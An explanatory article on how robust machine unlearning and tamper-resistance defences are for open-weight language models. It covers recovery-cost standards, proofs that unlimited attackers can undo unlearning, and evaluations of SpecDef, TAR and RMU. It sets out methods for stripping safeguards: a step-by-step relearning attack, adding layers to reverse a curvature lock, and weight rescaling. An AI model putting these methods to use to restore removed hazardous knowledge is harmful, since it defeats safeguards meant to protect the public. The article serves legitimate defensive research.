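# Absolute and relative worst-case standards for judging whether unlearning is robust

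## What unlearning is and how the recovery of removed knowledge is measured

Machine unlearning changes a trained AI model so that it loses some specified knowledge or ability while keeping the rest. It began as a privacy tool, so that a company asked to delete someone's data could remove it from its model as well as its database. Safety researchers have since taken on the harder task of stripping a language model of knowledge that would help someone build a biological or chemical weapon. Here an adversary wants the knowledge back and may have a complete copy of the model to work on. Whether the unlearning counts as *robust* then depends on how much effort recovering the knowledge must take, and researchers set that standard in quite different ways.

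### Weights, training and fine-tuning

A language model is a network of simple units whose behaviour depends on billions of numbers called *weights*, each of which sets the strength of one connection. Training adjusts the weights in response to the model's mistakes (*International AI Safety Report 2026*). Most of this happens in *pretraining*, where the model learns to predict each next token (a word or a piece of one) in an enormous body of text. *Fine-tuning* continues training from those weights on a much smaller, more specific body of text. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models of 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens. Their largest attempt to fine-tune hazardous biology into those models used 305 million tokens, less than a thousandth as many.

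A developer can keep a model's weights on its own servers and sell access, or it can publish them. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, call a model open-weight if anyone can download its parameters, and they note that a developer can open a closed model later but nobody can close an open one. Anyone who downloads the weights can switch off any external filter and fine-tune the model on whatever they like. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, acknowledge that enough data and fine-tuning steps can undo any safeguard, so a defence can at best make this laborious.

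### What unlearning asks for

*Position* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes the original task as removing the influence of one data point, so that nobody could tell the resulting model from one that never saw that point. With language models, the target grew from a single record to a whole topic, such as everything dangerous about bioweapons. The definition became less precise, because no list of data points can cover a whole topic. Retraining without the material would still solve the problem in principle, but *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Tan and colleagues, 2025) notes that it costs too much and that outside auditors rarely have the training data. The survey settles for a looser goal, that the model should stop memorising the unwanted content and preserve everything else.

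Two collections of text stand in for that goal. The *forget set* represents what should go and the *retain set* what should stay. Fan, Wang and colleagues (2027), in *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope*, write the task as one minimisation over the weights θ:

minimise ℓ_f(θ; forget set) + λ · ℓ_r(θ; retain set)

The term ℓ_f is small when the model performs poorly on the forget set, ℓ_r is small when the model performs well on the retain set, and λ sets the weight of ℓ_r relative to ℓ_f.

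Most of the safety work measures forgetting on one test, WMDP-Bio, which is the biology part of the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy. This public benchmark consists of four-choice questions that Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) commissioned from subject experts for *The WMDP Benchmark*. The biology questions cover knowledge that is close to bioweapons expertise or leads up to it, but they leave out the truly dangerous details. Random guessing scores 25%, but O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest answer scores 46%. They therefore also grade on a subset of 868 questions, which excludes those that three other models could answer from the options alone.

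Li and colleagues also demonstrated unlearning with their own method, CUT. It uses biology papers as the forget set and pushes the model's *activations* (the numbers passing between its layers) on those papers towards the pattern of a novice. On the retain set, general Wikipedia text, it keeps the activations as they were. Applied to Zephyr-7B, an open model with seven billion weights, CUT lowered the score on WMDP-Bio from 65.5% to 29.3%, while the score on MMLU, a broad exam of general knowledge, fell only from 58.5% to 57.0%. CUT also damaged the model's knowledge of neighbouring subjects, removing much of its ordinary virology.

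### Suppressing an answer and removing the knowledge

A score of 29.3% shows that the model no longer gives the answers, but not that the information has left the weights. Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, include both in their definition, which says that a system should no longer "exhibit or retain" the forgotten knowledge. Some methods can stop the model from giving the answers but hardly attempt to remove the information. For example, one family that Fan and colleagues describe trains the model to answer "I don't know" to questions from the forget set.

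To check for knowledge that the unlearned model's answers might not reveal, Li and colleagues trained simple classifiers, called probes, to read the right option directly off its activations. The probes did barely better than chance. They also ran an automated search for prompts that would jailbreak a larger model. Before unlearning, the search succeeded within 50 steps, but afterwards it had produced only gibberish after 2,500. Yet they concede in the same paper that CUT does not stop people from relearning the material in open models. So a model can show little sign of the knowledge in its answers or to a probe and still relearn it quickly.

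Quick refilling could just mean that the subject is easy to teach. Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, designed an experiment to separate the two possibilities. They trained a model on Harry Potter text and then unlearned it, after which the model named the character who campaigns for house-elves as "Emily". Next they fine-tuned it on excerpts from the books, having first taken out every sentence containing "Hermione" or "Granger". The model went back to answering "Hermione Granger". Since the name was nowhere in the new text, it had to come from the weights. (The trick worked best on shallow unlearning, with success rates above 70%, and became harder the longer the unlearning had run.)

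Knowledge that remains in a model after unlearning is called *residual knowledge*. *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (2026) examines how it can return in networks small enough to inspect weight by weight, where the "knowledge" is a set of logical clauses. After one clause was erased, fine-tuning on unrelated clauses moved the weights in almost exactly the opposite direction from the erasure. The evidence from larger models is less direct. *Measure, Don't Optimize* (2026) scores how accessible the forgotten knowledge still is inside a model before any attack, and models with higher scores needed markedly fewer fine-tuning steps to recover it (a rank correlation of −0.70).

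### A relearning attack, step by step

The usual way to look for residual knowledge is to try to bring it back. A relearning attack goes like this:

1. Take a copy of the unlearned model and record its score on a *forget test*, a set of questions about the removed subject.
2. Gather text to fine-tune on: part of the forget set, public articles on nearby topics, or even something unrelated. Keep the test questions and their answers out of it.
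3. Pick the settings, above all the learning rate, which governs how far each training step moves the weights.
4. Fine-tune, pausing at intervals to run the forget test again.
5. Do it all over with other text and other settings, and keep the most successful run.

The scale of these attacks varies widely. The attack in *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) makes five passes over 50 documents from the forget set, with a limit of 500 steps. O'Brien and colleagues ran their attacks for about 10,000 steps, which took some 17 hours on two high-end graphics processors. The TRIAGE attack deliberately uses little compute and is the same for every model. This makes it a fair way to rank unlearning methods, but it doesn't measure their absolute robustness, as its designers say.

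Plotting the forget-test score against the number of steps gives a *learning curve*. On WMDP-Bio the floor is 25%, and the natural ceiling is the model's score before unlearning. A curve that rises sharply within a few dozen steps, on text that could hardly have taught the subject, suggests suppression. A long, gradual rise looks more like ordinary learning. The curve can be summarized as a single number by choosing a target score and recording the step at which the curve first reaches it.

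Measured recovery depends on the number of relearning steps, the learning rate and the text used for relearning. In one experiment by Hu and colleagues, the attack's success rate fell after 40 relearning steps, so the last point on a curve may understate the highest rate the attack reached. A flat curve may only mean that the attacker chose poor settings, such as too low a learning rate. In the relearning runs of *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (2026), those with learning rates below 10⁻⁶ had still not converged after 510 steps. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) found that text in the same format about different people revived the forgotten answers, while text about the same people in a different format did not.

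Slow relearning doesn't prove that the knowledge is gone. *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) takes a network that learned an artificial grammar and then, through fine-tuning, stopped using some of its rules. It retrains the network on the full grammar and counts the steps until those rules reappear at a rate of 0.45 (their normal rate is 0.5). For the simplest rules, this took longer than teaching them to a network with random weights, because the training first had to undo the suppression.

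### Recovery cost

These readings become comparable once there is a definition behind them. Let S(θ) be the score on the forget test of a model with weights θ. An attack a turns θ into new weights a(θ) and costs c(a). Fix a target score s and a family A of permitted attacks. The *recovery cost* is

C(θ) = min { c(a) : a in A, S(a(θ)) ≥ s }

or, in words, the price of the cheapest permitted attack that lifts the model to the target. If no attack in A gets there, C(θ) is infinite. If the model already scores s before anyone touches it, C(θ) is zero.

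Taking the minimum makes this a worst-case measure. The result is for an attacker who already knows the best text and the best learning rate, and less effective attackers don't affect it. Widening A can therefore lower the minimum but never raise it. The ranking of unlearning methods can also change with A. Fan and colleagues found that one group of methods held up better when the attacker fine-tuned on part of the forget set, and a different group held up better when the attacker fine-tuned on unrelated tasks.

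Experiments can therefore only bound C(θ) from above. If a laboratory tries thirty attacks and the shortest successful one takes 400 steps, then C(θ) is at most 400 steps, but it could be lower, because an untried attack might need only 40.

Papers can measure an attack that recovers removed knowledge in different units. Casper and colleagues list tokens, training steps, compute and effort, and the choice can completely change how robust the unlearning seems. They estimate that an attack of thousands of steps may take minutes and cost tens of dollars, so resisting one may be less impressive than it sounds. Money or working time is a more natural unit for judging what a real attacker can manage, but most papers count steps, presumably because they are far easier to count.

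Some papers instead fix a budget and report the best score the attacker reaches within it. The two forms give the same information at any one point, because C(θ) is at least B exactly when no permitted attack using less than B reaches s.

### Three standards

With C(θ) in hand, each of the proposed standards for robust unlearning fits on one line.

- **The fixed bar:** C(θ) ≥ B, where B is a cost that somebody has chosen in advance.
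- **The never-trained comparison:** C(θ) ≥ ρ · C(θ_ref), where θ_ref is a model trained in the same way without the hazardous material, and ρ is a number near 1.
- **The outside comparison:** C(θ) ≥ C_out, where C_out is the cost of the cheapest route to the same ability that does not use this model.

The fixed bar is an absolute standard because it depends only on the model and the number B. The comparison with a model never trained on the removed material is a relative standard. It loosens the old privacy definition, which requires that nobody can tell the two models apart, and requires only that attacking the unlearned model take about as much effort as attacking the never-trained one. Both efforts must be measured with the same family of attacks and the same target score, or their ratio is meaningless. Setting ρ slightly below 1 allows for noise. The never-trained model, θ_ref, is hard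 to obtain, although O'Brien and colleagues produced something close to it by filtering the pretraining text.

The outside comparison is also relative, but its baseline is other sources of the knowledge, such as other downloadable models, textbooks, search engines or a biologist willing to help, rather than the model's training. Effort must then be measured in money or time, because gradient steps can't measure the work of reading a textbook. Tse and colleagues apply the same idea to whole releases when they weigh the benefits of openness against *marginal* risk, the risk a model adds beyond what people could already do.

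The same model can pass some of these standards and fail others, as an example with invented figures shows. In this example, an attacker can bring an unlearned model back to 60% on WMDP-Bio for $2,000. The model passes the developer's fixed bar of $1,000. Bringing a never-trained model to the same score would cost $20,000, so with ρ = 0.9 the unlearned model would have to cost at least $18,000. It fails this never-trained comparison badly, which suggests that much of the knowledge is still in the weights. It passes the outside comparison, because an attacker could reach 60% by spending $500 on another open model that was never unlearned.

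Suppose that other model had never come out, and the next cheapest route was $6,000 worth of private tuition. The unlearned model would then fail the outside comparison too, even though its weights had not changed. Or suppose the subject were so easy that a never-trained model could learn it for $300. An unlearned model with a recovery cost of $290 would then pass the never-trained comparison but fall far short of the $1,000 bar.

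## Why no model can resist an attacker with unlimited data and compute

Each of the three standards compares the recovery cost C(θ) with a finite value. A stricter-sounding standard would require that no attack succeed, however much data and compute the attacker uses, so C(θ) would have to be infinite. No model can meet this standard, and the argument for that uses only four premises.

### The argument, premise by premise

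1. The attacker holds a complete copy of the weights, and nobody can take it back.
2. The attacker may train that copy on any data, for any number of steps.
3. The attacker may also throw the weights away, start from random numbers and train a new model.
4. Training from random numbers can produce the ability in question.

It follows that, for every θ,

C(θ) ≤ C_scratch

where C_scratch is the cost of the cheapest training run from random weights that reaches the target score s. The recovery cost is always finite, and it can never exceed the cost of training from scratch.

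Casper and colleagues rely on the first two premises when they concede that enough fine-tuning undoes any safeguard. These premises don't quite prove it, because training can get stuck. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (Rosati, Carbo and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example, a model whose output is a·b·x. If a and b are both zero, the gradient (the slope that training follows) is also zero, so training never changes the weights. The third premise closes this gap, because an attacker can start over with new weights instead of the stuck ones.

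The fourth premise is safe because a developer who unlearns a subject starts with a model that learned it in training. But the premise assumes that the attacker can get suitable text. If the dangerous details existed only in a locked archive, unlimited compute might not be enough, so "unlimited" has to cover data as well.

The ceiling on the data and compute an attacker needs to reach s can be much lower than the amount used to train the released model, because a far smaller model may reach s. Zephyr-7B already scored above 60% on WMDP-Bio before unlearning, so if s is 60% on that test, the ceiling for any model, however large, is at most what it takes to train something like Zephyr. The ceiling is higher for an attacker who also wants a large model's general skill, but then s has to be a score on a test of both the hazardous knowledge and that skill, which WMDP-Bio isn't.

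### What follows and what doesn't

Every unlearned model fails a standard that allows the attacker unlimited data and compute. So does a model that was never trained on the hazardous material, because an attacker can teach it that material, normally with much less than C_scratch, since the model has already learned English and general biology. The standard therefore can't distinguish good unlearning from bad, or either from no unlearning.

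The argument shows that unlearning in any model can be undone at some price, but not whether that price is $20 or $20 million, so it doesn't show how well a model resists attackers with limited budgets. Tse and colleagues describe the aim of tamper-resistant fine-tuning as making safeguards so hard to remove that the work is closer to full retraining than to a few training steps. Defenders are therefore aiming for roughly the upper limit, which is full retraining, but they are far from reaching it. Tse and colleagues also note that fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples has broken state-of-the-art unlearning.

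An attacker who really does train from scratch also gains nothing from the release. They would have been just as dangerous if the developer had kept the model private. (Other public models can bring the effective ceiling down further.)

### Why curvature limits the speed of training

Most attackers would rather start from the released weights, and a developer might hope to make those weights useless as a starting point by slowing all further training. The strongest formal result on this approach is in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, which largely the same group published in February 2026. The convergence rate is how quickly training settles on a solution.

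Training lowers the *loss*, a measure of the model's error, by moving the weights downhill in small steps:

θ_new = θ − η · ∇ℓ(θ)

Here ∇ℓ(θ) is the gradient and η is the learning rate. The gradient is only accurate near the point where it was computed, and *curvature* measures how quickly it changes as the weights move. For a loss with a single weight w, ℓ = ½hw², the curvature is h and the gradient is hw, so each step multiplies w by (1 − ηh). If η is larger than 2/h, the magnitude of w grows with every step and training diverges.

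When many weights share a learning rate η, the sharpest direction limits how large η can be. Suppose one direction has curvature 100 and another has curvature 1. Then η must stay below 0.02, and each step covers less than 2% of the remaining distance along the gentle direction. If someone raises the sharp curvature to 1,000,000, η must stay below 0.000002, and each step covers less than 0.0002% of that distance.

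For a whole network, a matrix of second derivatives called the *Hessian*, H, records the curvature. Its largest *singular value*, σ₁(H), is the most it can stretch any vector. A constant L, at least as large as σ₁(H), bounds how fast the gradient can change. The paper builds on a classical result by the mathematician Yurii Nesterov about the best possible method that uses only gradients. For a bowl-shaped loss, this method comes within ε of the lowest loss once the number of steps k satisfies

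k ≥ √(2L · ‖θ₀ − θ*‖² / ε) − 1

where θ₀ is the starting point and θ* the solution. A defender could try to increase the distance ‖θ₀ − θ*‖, but pretrained weights already lie close to good solutions for most tasks, and methods that push them away have not worked. A defender could also try to trap the attacker at a bad local minimum, a dip in the loss that isn't the lowest. Such traps are rare and hard to find, and training with some added noise escapes them. That leaves L.

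The formula gives only a sufficient number of steps, so raising L weakens the guarantee of fast training without proving that training will be slow. The case that training is actually slow rests on the blow-up limit above and on experiments.

### A lock that leaves the outputs alone

The group's method, SpecDef (short for Spectral Deformation), relies on a theorem that some part of the Hessian contains one of the network's weight matrices as a factor. Stretching that matrix therefore raises a lower bound on σ₁(H). The size of the increase also depends on how well the neighbouring factors align with the matrix.

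The a·b·x model shows how this can leave the outputs unchanged. With a = b = 1, the output is x. With a = 0.001 and b = 1,000, the output is still x, but if the loss is half the squared error, the curvature with respect to a is b²x², a million times larger than before. SpecDef does the same with matrices by multiplying the largest singular values of a weight matrix by a number α and inserting an extra layer that cancels the change. The experiments modified the 25 largest singular values in each of five randomly chosen layers. Modifying ten layers of GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI with 20 billion weights, took less than 15 seconds. Even when α was a billion, scores on general benchmarks changed by at most a point.

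Many language models fail to learn at learning rates below about 10⁻⁶, because the updates become too small to have any effect. The defender picks α large enough that every stable learning rate falls in that range. At α = 10,000, every standard relearning attack on an unlearned Llama-3.1-8B model broke the model instead of restoring the knowledge. Muon did best among the optimisers that estimate the curvature and correct for it, but it also failed in every run once α reached 100,000.

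The lock applies to training on any task. *Locking Open Weight Models with Spectral Deformation*, an earlier workshop version by Rosati, Dionicio and colleagues, aimed to make training too slow and unstable for any downstream use. A hospital that wanted to fine-tune the model on its own notes would face the same obstacle as an attacker.

### What it costs to undo the lock

The group then proved two theorems about the limits of any such lock. The first shows that a defender can raise curvature without limit only through the weight matrices. It assumes a feed-forward network with bounded inputs, and *activation functions* (the simple nonlinear functions between layers) that hardly stretch their inputs and have similarly limited first and second derivatives. Under these assumptions, inputs can contribute only a fixed factor to the curvature, and activations only a factor of about one. The assumptions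 look mild, since language models have bounded token embeddings (the vectors that represent each token) and the common activation functions qualify. The group thinks only a very exotic architecture would escape the result.

The second theorem bounds how many layers an attacker needs to add to reverse the defence. Let M be the largest singular value among the network's n weight matrices. An attacker can reduce it to M^(1/k), without changing the outputs, by adding at most (k − 1)·n linear layers. This works because a stretch of 1,000,000 is the same as two successive stretches of 1,000, or three of 100, and these are small enough for training to work. The model's size grows in proportion to k, but the k that the attacker needs grows only with the logarithm of M. If the defender squares M, the attacker has to double k.

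The experiments fit this argument. With one layer of Llama-3.1-8B locked, the attacker needed one extra layer at α = 10⁵, two at 10⁶ and three at 10⁹. Relearning then took between 30 and 130 steps, compared with 80 for the unlocked model. Locking every layer of SmolLM2, which has 360 million weights, made the reversal take more memory and compute. The attacker had to enlarge the locked model about fourfold at α = 10⁵, sixfold at 10⁶ and tenfold at 10⁷. In the most demanding case, memory use rose from 1.63 to 9.30 gigabytes and the time per training step rose from 2.7 to 7.5 seconds, so an attack that would have taken a day would still take less than three.

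The attacker recovers the training speed that the model would have had without the lock, but this doesn't restore the knowledge itself. If relearning would have taken 10,000 steps because unlearning really had removed the material, it should still take about 10,000 steps, each a few times slower. So the theorem bounds the extra protection that a lock can add, but it doesn't apply to the robustness the model already had.

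### How far the theorem reaches

The group concludes that the attack applies to any open-weight safety method that works by maximising the time to converge on unsafe objectives. But the theorems cover only weight changes that raise curvature without changing the model's outputs. The broader conclusion also relies on the earlier argument that distance and local minima are poor ways to slow convergence, which is an interpretation of the evidence, not a proof. Neither theorem limits training-data filtering, because filtering doesn't work by raising curvature.

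The theorem also assumes that the attacker knows or suspects someone has tampered with the curvature, so the group separates two settings. In the *safety regime*, nobody is attacking the model, and the aim is to stop users from removing safeguards by accident. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) traces such accidents during ordinary fine-tuning to the curvature of the loss, which bends training back towards the sensitive weights even after a defence has steered it away. A lock like SpecDef could be useful in this setting. In the *security regime*, the attacker is motivated and may be skilled, and the group rules out convergence control as a way to get guarantees. They note that even a large training bill would only deter people with little skill or money, and wouldn't stop a state from developing weapons.

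The analysis excludes attackers with the resources to train a model from scratch and those who can *distil* the model, meaning train a new one to imitate its outputs. The from-scratch argument already covers the first group. Leaving out distillation is a bigger problem, because it can take far fewer resources than training from scratch, and the theorem gives no estimate of how many it needs. The theorem also doesn't cover attacks that leave the weights unchanged and work through the prompt.

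### Attempts to get around the limit

One response is to refine the curvature approach by tying the slowdown to particular kinds of data, so that ordinary users could still fine-tune. The SpecDef group suggested this and followed up in July 2026 with a paper on distribution-specific curvature control. Rosati and colleagues say its guarantees hold under specified attack assumptions. Limiting the slowdown to certain data would deal with the hospital's problem, but a defense that still works by raising curvature through the weights looks open to the same reversal.

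Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers*, add *plateaus*, regions where the loss is nearly flat, and report that unlearned models then resist relearning better while largely keeping their usefulness. The SpecDef group had warned that flattening the loss alone should help the attacker, since gentle curvature allows larger steps. These positions don't directly conflict, because Nguyen and colleagues use plateaus alongside curvature. However, their evidence is experimental and doesn't establish a minimum effort needed for recovery. Longer attacks give good reason for caution about such evidence, since in all 72 defended training runs in *A Few Steps Further* (2026), the model ended up more harmful than it was at release.

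In October 2026, Rosati and colleagues showed that having zero information at release doesn't guarantee that a model takes more than one training step to recover. Their result counters another response, that good unlearning doesn't depend on slow convergence because recovery should be slow if the information is gone. They measure information as *mutual information*, which is zero when a model's output gives no clue to the right answer. Take a model with one weight that outputs a·x, where x is +1 or −1 and the right answer is x itself. At a = 0 the output is always zero, so it contains no information about the answer. One training step with a learning rate of 1 moves a from 0 to 1, which makes the model right every time.

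SpecDef exploits the more general problem, which is that many different sets of weights compute the same function, and so contain the same information in this sense, but train at different speeds. A guarantee based on information alone can therefore be no stronger than what holds for the set that trains fastest. In a single run on a small language model that had gone through unlearning, switching to an equivalent set of weights that trains faster cut recovery from 280 steps to 25.

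Rosati and colleagues also applied the idea to the models from *Deep Ignorance*, fine-tuning them on WMDP-Bio questions for 293 steps. The filtered model reached 58.5% on those questions and the unfiltered one 68.9%. When the filtered model was first rescaled, which took little compute and left its outputs unchanged, it reached 69.3%. They conclude that filtering may give little or no tamper resistance once such changes are allowed. This seems too strong, because the rescaled filtered model scored 54.0% on questions held out of the attack and the unfiltered one 60.0%. Some of the gap therefore remained, although the spread across three runs was wide. The comparison also rescales only the filtered model to learn faster, whereas a worst-case measure would use the fastest-learning version of both.

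To get past the limit, the group suggests changing the architecture and using tools from conventional security. As an architectural change, *Locking Pretrained Weights via Deep Low-Rank Residual Distillation* (2026) replaces blocks of the network with much deeper ones that copy their outputs, so the usual fine-tuning recipes probably won't carry over. This would presumably do little against an attacker with enough compute to distil the model back into an ordinary architecture. *Gradient Immunity* (2026) adds a layer that stops harmful examples from producing any weight updates. The protection fails once some harmful examples get through the layer, which is hard to prevent when the attacker chooses the examples.

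Choi's *Secret Coordinates* applies the rewriting trick with a secret key. The developer uses the key to choose which of many equivalent sets of weights to publish, so that editing the model should be easy with the key and hard without it. Choi proves this difference in difficulty for one type of edit in a two-layer linear model, which is much simpler than a language model.

Cryptographic and hardware methods challenge the first premise, that users hold a copy of the model they can alter. The SpecDef paper mentions hardware attestation, where a chip proves what software it is running, and functional encryption, where a key reveals the result of a computation but not the data behind it. Users who receive only encrypted weights, or weights that run only on approved chips, don't have such a copy. But then the model isn't open-weight in the ordinary sense, and anyone able to train a model from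 scratch doesn't need the released weights.

These methods are also immature, and Tse and colleagues say that nobody has yet demonstrated them at the scale of frontier models. *LoREnc* (2026) encrypts part of a model's weights and keeps the keys in protected hardware, but it is designed for practical resistance to known extraction methods and doesn't claim that recovery is cryptographically impossible. Many ordinary devices also lack graphics processors with the necessary protection, according to *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection* (2026). That paper studies the alternative of scrambling the weights, and finds that changing the keys regularly, normally good practice, can weaken this protection because each new key gives the attacker another scrambled version of the same weights to compare with the others.

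## A fixed bar with a stated attacker budget

An attacker with enough resources can undo unlearning in any open-weight model, so the most direct standard sets a minimum on the resources needed. The developer describes an attacker, states the attacker's budget B, and calls the unlearning robust if no such attacker can recover the knowledge within that budget. This is the condition C(θ) ≥ B, and most research on tamper resistance has used some version of it.

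### Why the attacker should set the standard

An unlearned model does harm when somebody who wants a weapon gets real help from it. That depends on the person's money, skill and patience, and on how hard the model is to restore, not on how some other model would have behaved. Suppose two models each cost $50 to restore, one because the unlearning was shallow and the other because the subject is easy to teach from nothing. Both models put potential victims at the same risk.

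Other branches of security already work this way. Testing laboratories rate safes by how many minutes they resist a burglar with specified tools, and cryptographers choose key lengths by estimating how much computing an eavesdropper would need. Such claims are useful partly because they can be proved wrong. If a burglar with those tools opens a thirty-minute safe in ten minutes, the rating was mistaken. A claim that a model "resists tampering", with no stated attacker budget, is much harder to refute.

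The fixed bar is also practical to test, since testing requires only the released model and a competent attacker, with no second model to pretrain.

### Strong and weak resistance

An early formal version comes from Rosati, Wehner and colleagues (2024), in *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks*. Their attacker fine-tunes a safe model on harmful data for as many steps as a compute budget allows. The defender chooses a measure of harmfulness f and the highest acceptable value φ. If θ_t stands for the weights after t steps of the attack, *strong resistance* means that

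f(θ_t) ≤ φ for every t

and *weak resistance* means that this holds up to some number of steps, which the defender tries to push beyond the attacker's budget. Weak resistance is a fixed bar with the cost counted in steps.

Strong resistance corresponds to an infinite recovery cost. The group excluded attackers who can train a model from scratch, so the simplest argument against an infinite cost doesn't apply. But the definition has another weakness, because the stuck model a·b·x, with both weights at zero, satisfies the formula even though an attacker can free it by nudging the weights off zero before starting. The group's threat model allows this, since it gives attackers complete access to the weights and lets them change the architecture and the training loss. For strong resistance, the group points to cryptographic methods that prevent unauthorised changes to the weights.

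A model with random weights would resist any short attack but be useless, so the paper adds further conditions. *Stability* requires the defended model to perform about as well as before on harmless tasks. *Generalization* requires the defence to hold against harmful data the defender never used. *Trainability* requires harmless fine-tuning to still work in about the usual number of steps. The group treats trainability as optional, but warns that without it ordinary users would push to have the defence removed. The SpecDef lock fails this condition because it blocks all fine-tuning.

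The value of φ also needs a decision. The strict choice is the harmfulness of the safeguarded model before any attack. A looser choice asks only that the defended model end up less harmful than the undefended one after the same attack, which the group accepts as an early research goal and not as a real defence. (The looser choice is really a relative standard, with the undefended model as the comparison.)

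None of this sets how many steps are enough. *Representation Noising* (2024) proposes a defence that scrambles the model's activations on harmful text, and defines resistance as maximising the minimum number of training steps that a successful attack needs. That definition can rank two defences, but it doesn't set a minimum number of steps for a defence to pass.

### TAR and its re-evaluation

*Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024) considers an attacker who has the full weights and "reasonable" compute, for example enough for 500 steps of fine-tuning. It assumes that nobody will spend a large fraction of the original pretraining compute.

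TAR (Tampering Attack Resistance) starts from a model that has already gone through unlearning or refusal training. In each round, it simulates several attackers fine-tuning the current weights and measures how much of the unwanted ability each one recovers. It then adjusts the pre-attack weights so that the same attacks would do worse, while a second term protects the model's general skills. Calculating exactly how a change in the pre-attack weights would affect the result of an attack may be infeasible, so TAR treats each attack as a fixed shift added to the weights.

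A defence can satisfy a budget without offering much protection. The group first trained the model to make the simulated attacker's prediction error as large as possible. The model learned to make the error rise sharply in the first few steps of the attack, after which the attacker recovered quickly. They then rewarded the model for being as uncertain as possible after the attack. This held the attacker back for the whole simulated run, but the objective doesn't reward resistance beyond the length of that run.

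Tamirisa and colleagues tested TAR with up to 26 attacks that varied the learning rate, optimiser, batch size and data. They added some of these attacks after finding that they broke intermediate versions of the method. This was thorough for 2024, and they reported resistance to hundreds of steps. However, their headline comparison averages the results over the attacks, so a defence that stopped 25 attacks and failed against one could still have a high average, even though a real attacker needs only one attack that works.

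Later in 2024, Qi, Wei and colleagues re-tested TAR and Representation Noising in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. Changing the random seed, the training software, the learning-rate schedule, the prompt template or the fine-tuning data overturned the original conclusions, according to the summary in *A Few Steps Further*. An attacker can make such changes with almost no effort, for example by rerunning a failed attack with another random seed. The original tests took the minimum in C(θ) over too small a family of attacks A, so their result was too high.

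O'Brien and colleagues left TAR out of their comparisons because it was expensive and delicate to train. Earlier tests had also found that it struggled against fine-tuning and damaged the model's fluency and unrelated abilities. Casper and colleagues report that, across the field, designers of defences often claim resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning examples, while outside testers find that the best methods last several hundred steps. Part of this gap comes from the difference in units, since 10,000 examples at 16 per step make 625 steps.

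### Where the methods stood in 2026

In February 2026, *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* tested ten earlier defences against the same relearning attack. Most of the tests used the open model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The attacker fine-tuned until the model passed 60% on WMDP-Bio or reached 510 steps, and repeated this with three random seeds at each of five learning rates. The table gives the average number of steps for some of the methods at three of those rates. RMU is related to CUT and pushes the activations on hazardous text towards a random pattern. NPO trains the model to treat the forget set as examples of bad answers, and NPO-SAM also tries to make the result stable under small changes to the weights.

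| Defence | Score before attack | Steps at 10⁻⁶ | Steps at 10⁻⁵ | Steps at 3 × 10⁻⁵ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.2% | 93 | 20 | 10 |
| RMU | 25.9% | not reached | 30 | 23 |
| Representation Noising | 32.5% | not reached | 30 | 33 |
| NPO | 28.2% | not reached | 40 | 46 |
| NPO-SAM | 27.5% | not reached | 43 | 63 |
| TAR | 29.0% | not reached | 66 | 66 |

TAR looks almost perfect at the smallest learning rate, where 510 steps raised its score only from 29.0% to 30.7%. A tester who used only that rate would conclude that TAR had passed a 500-step bar, even though it lasted 66 steps at an ordinary rate.

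The top row gives the baseline for the others. The untouched model scores below the 60% target, so even an attacker who starts from a model with no unlearning needs 10 steps to reach it at the highest rate. RMU raises this to 23, so it adds about 13 steps. TAR adds 56, which is better but still a very small amount of training.

The comparison also included the filtered model that O'Brien and colleagues found resistant to up to 10,000 steps. Here it passed 60% after 126 steps at the highest learning rate. The two attacks differ in more than length, and a step count means little unless the tester also states the text, learning rate and scoring method.

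Newer unlearning methods do better against at least some attacks. Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, start from the fact that a model's activations vary mostly along a few directions. Ordinary unlearning changes the model mainly along those directions, and relearning easily reverses the changes. For a direction in which the activations have variance σ², they derive an approximate formula for the share of the change that an attacker reverses in T steps:

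share reversed ≈ 1 − exp(−c · σ² · T)

where c is a constant. If c·σ² is 0.1, to pick a number, the attacker reverses 90% of the change in 23 steps. In a direction with a hundredth of the variance, the same recovery takes 2,300 steps. Their method therefore concentrates the unlearning in the low-variance directions.

Xiao and colleagues tested their method by unlearning a whole forget set, fine-tuning on 80% of it and measuring how much of the other 20% came back. On the cybersecurity part of WMDP, a basic unlearning method let the score return to 55.8%, close to the original model's 57.6%. Adding an earlier robustness technique lowered this to 37.2%, and adding the new method as well lowered it to 31.6%, so most of the improvement came from the earlier technique. Xiao and colleagues also write that the low-variance directions stay effectively unrecovered under any bounded budget. By their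 own formula, this is true only of budgets that are small compared with 1/(c·σ²), and 2,300 steps is well within reach of an ordinary attacker. They also argue that the attacker's gradients in these directions average out however long the training runs, but their experiments use only one type of attack.

The other evidence from 2026 mostly concerns defences that protect a model's refusals, so it bears more on the fixed bar as a standard than on unlearning. In May, *A Few Steps Further* examined the simplest thing an attacker can change, the length of training. It surveyed fifteen defences and found that each assumes a limited attacker. Some keep the model safe as long as its weights or activations move only a bounded distance. Others strip useful structure from the activations on harmful text, train against a short simulated attack as TAR does, or tie harmful learning to a general loss of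 capability so that an attacked model becomes useless. Once the weights are public, an attacker can exceed the distance or number of steps the defender assumed.

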